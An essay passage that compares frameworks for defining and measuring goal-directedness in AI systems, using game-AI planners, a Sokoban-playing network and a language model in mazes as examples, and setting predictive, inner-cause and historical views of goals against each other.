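In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed six properties of goal-directed systems, which Kenton and colleagues list as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Planning and consequentialism together are close to choice by predicted outcome, and flexibility is close to replanning. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* do reasonably well on these three but badly on scale, which concerns effects over long times and distances, since their plans average 1.5 actions. They also have little self-awareness, because the planner records where a soldier is but not whether he is hurt.

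Kenton and colleagues observe that Ngo has in mind systems that are agentic in a much stronger sense than theirs. That seems right, and scale has more to do with what a system's goal is than with whether it has one. A soldier trying to kill one man in the next few seconds has a small goal, but still has one. Ngo's list also lacks a separate entry for a goal representation, which the comparison of the two HTN guards suggests is essential.

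*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; University of Michigan working paper, updated July 2026) defines an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. Chai and Railton describe agents by seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Together these form what they call a "functional kind", because a system that has them can pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances.

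Chai and Railton count even simple systems as agents. One is a sponge larva, which can't plan but swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef. Another is a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when dust builds up. They exclude a grain of sand that happens to move in the same pattern as the larva. A Pac-Man ghost would probably qualify as an agent with a low profile.

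Using their list to decide what makes an architecture goal-directed would be circular, because goal-directedness is one of its seven entries. But the list includes learning, which the five features leave out. A system that detects when an action doesn't have the expected result can correct its own action model, which the toy planner's guard can't do.

The third list, from Chiappetta and Mahari's *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), comes with a proposed scoring method. Evaluators score an AI system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, based on its behaviour in planning tasks, tool use and stress tests. They then average the five scores. An average below 1 puts a system at level 0, and 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. The levels are meant to indicate how much human oversight a system needs. Chiappetta and Mahari call the method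 a proposal, not a validated benchmark.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, reproduces the score descriptions. A purpose score of 0 means "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive," which combines two different conditions. The 512-entry guard has no goal representation but behaves like a planner in hundreds of situations, so an evaluator who sees only its behaviour would have no reason to give it a 0. The same evaluator might wrongly give a 0 to the guard that keeps a goal but has no usable actions.

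Averaging with equal weights also lets one capacity make up for the absence of another. A system with 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, placing it at level 3, which Chiappetta and Mahari associate with persistent, self-directed goal pursuit. This combination may never occur, but the formula should exclude it if purpose is necessary. The average may matter less than a system's behavior when deciding how closely to supervise it, because a dangerous lookup table would need supervision too.

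### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that all such scores describe how well a chosen model fits a system, and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They begin with three variations on the mouse-and-cheese example that MacDermott and colleagues use.

1. There is no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so nothing distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't.
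2. A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its random behaviour.
3. A black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so again every choice is equally good.

MacDermott's measure gives zero in all three cases, provided that utility depends only on getting the cheese or ending up in the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure, which allows for a system's abilities, might handle such cases. But that measure divides by the difference between the best achievable result and a random one, which is zero for the stone, so the stone's score is undefined.

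The examples show that behaviour can fail to reveal a goal, but each has a counterpart in the games where the code does reveal it. A *F.E.A.R.* soldier on a level without a player still has KillEnemy among his goals. If we remove every action from the toy planner's table, its guard stands as still as a stone, but unlike a stone, it will attack as soon as we put the actions back. The counterpart to the black hole is a bomb that is about to kill the player whatever the guard does. The planner's table has no entry for the bomb, so the guard still reloads, walks in and shoots.

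Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely a goal is specified. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and would it still want cheese it couldn't eat until tomorrow? More generally, they ask how to tell a goal with n conditions from one with the same n conditions plus another. Their everyday example is winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin.

In *F.E.A.R.*, the goal array shows which conditions a soldier's goal includes. KillEnemy sets only TargetIsDead, so "kill the target and end with a loaded gun" is a different goal, one that also sets WeaponLoaded. If every variable had two values, the array could represent 3¹⁷ − 1 different goals, or about 129 million. It has no variable for time, so the soldier's goal can't be to kill the target within a minute. Whether he is trying to kill this particular player or any player depends on the targeting system, which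 a programmer can also read.

The array doesn't determine what its variables represent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow, and conclude that a goal may lie partly outside the system that has it. Likewise, if a bug set TargetIsDead to true whenever the target lay down, soldiers would stop shooting at living players. To call this an error, we have to refer to what the variable was supposed to track. We can read from the code exactly which condition the soldier is trying to satisfy, but not that the condition means death.

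Learned networks have no such array. The Sokoban network might be trying to finish levels, put boxes on targets or connect boxes to targets by routes, and its behaviour on ordinary levels fits all three. The network still forms routes on levels with no player, which favours the third. But each new distinction needs a new experiment, and without a fixed list of variables, researchers can't tell when they have tested enough. The choice of variables also affects the scores. According to MacDermott and colleagues, their scores may change if an observer records an outcome in fine detail instead of as a yes or no.

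Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a system's goal if the system is an optimal agent, generalises perfectly and acts in environments that the experimenter can design. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a system's internals doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, because the same goal can have very different implementations. A planner that searches backwards and one that searches forwards may have the same goal but few mechanisms in common. A probe trained on some systems may therefore fail on others.

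They support this with their experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, in which neither linear nor non-linear classifiers could identify from a network's raw weights which of two tasks it had learned. Both tasks involved sorting points into two classes, but each drew its points from a different pair of bell-shaped distributions. A straight line could separate the classes in each task, so every network could learn its task.

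This result bears very little on systems that hold an explicit goal. The networks only sorted points, with no actions to choose and no outcome to bring about, so they had no goal representation for a classifier to find. The weights must still have contained the information about the task, at least if the two versions of the task call for different answers to some of the same points, because the weights are what make one trained network answer differently from another.

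A similar experiment could easily fail on planners. Imagine 1,000 copies of the toy planner, half with the goal "target is dead" and half with "guard is inside". If each copy stored its data in a different random order, a classifier reading the raw memory would probably do no better than chance at identifying a copy's goal. Every copy would still have its goal in a slot, where its own search procedure would find it.

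The experiment is better evidence against a universal goal detector. The Sokoban studies used a less ambitious method, training probes on one network's activity while it played and then changing that activity. Taufeeque and colleagues later found the same kinds of channels in four more networks, so implementations may vary less when the design and task stay the same.

Research on mice poses a more serious challenge to the first candidate feature. El-Gaby and colleagues found that mice represent their progress through a task, from which Rajcic and Søgaard infer that an animal needn't represent a goal explicitly to reach it. The toy HTN planner shows that this is possible, since it keeps track of the remaining steps without specifying that the target should end up dead. But such a system may keep taking actions that don't work, as the planner's guard does when it goes on shooting even though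 bullets are useless. A devaluation test could show whether a mouse would do the equivalent.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather study how such behaviour develops in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the goals are. Players of *F.E.A.R.* watched behaviour in a similar setting, and they still thought enemies who were looking for cover were trying to flank them.

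### Where the three views disagree

Some cases remain difficult even when we know everything about how they were built. On the predictive view, the guard with the 512-entry table has the goal of killing the player to the same extent as the planner's guard, as long as the two would behave alike. On the inner-cause view, it doesn't have this goal, because TargetDead only determines when it stops. On the historical view, it has the goal because a planner filled in the table to get the target killed. On this view, a guard with an identical table that arose by accident would have no goal, even though no test of the two guards could distinguish them.

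The views divide differently over the *F.E.A.R.* rat. The goal of killing the player doesn't help predict anything the rat does, so a predictive theorist wouldn't attribute that goal to it, unless the theory also covers what the rat would do with a soldier's actions. On the historical view, the rat probably lacks the goal too, since the designers withheld those actions and wanted a harmless rat. An inner-cause theorist can say that the rat has the goal but never acts on it, much as Davidson allows that someone can have a reason without acting for that reason. This seems the best description, because it also explains why adding a single attack to the rat's list of actions would make it dangerous.

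On all three views, the Sokoban network has some goal involving boxes and targets, but the views differ on whether it also aims to take short routes. Training penalised every move, so on the historical view saving moves is part of the goal. The network's internal mechanism favours whichever route connects first, so on the inner-cause view it has no separate aim of saving moves. On the predictive view, we can treat the network as having that aim on ordinary levels, but we would have to stop doing so after seeing it choose a long route that Taufeeque and colleagues had partly filled in.

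The predictive view supports saying that the language model has the goal of reaching G, perhaps with a weaker attraction to keys. Applying the historical view requires deciding which history counts, because training may have given the model a general tendency to follow instructions, but the person who wrote the prompt chose G. The inner-cause view requires evidence that the model uses its information about G to select moves that lead there, and copying activity between mazes did not provide it.
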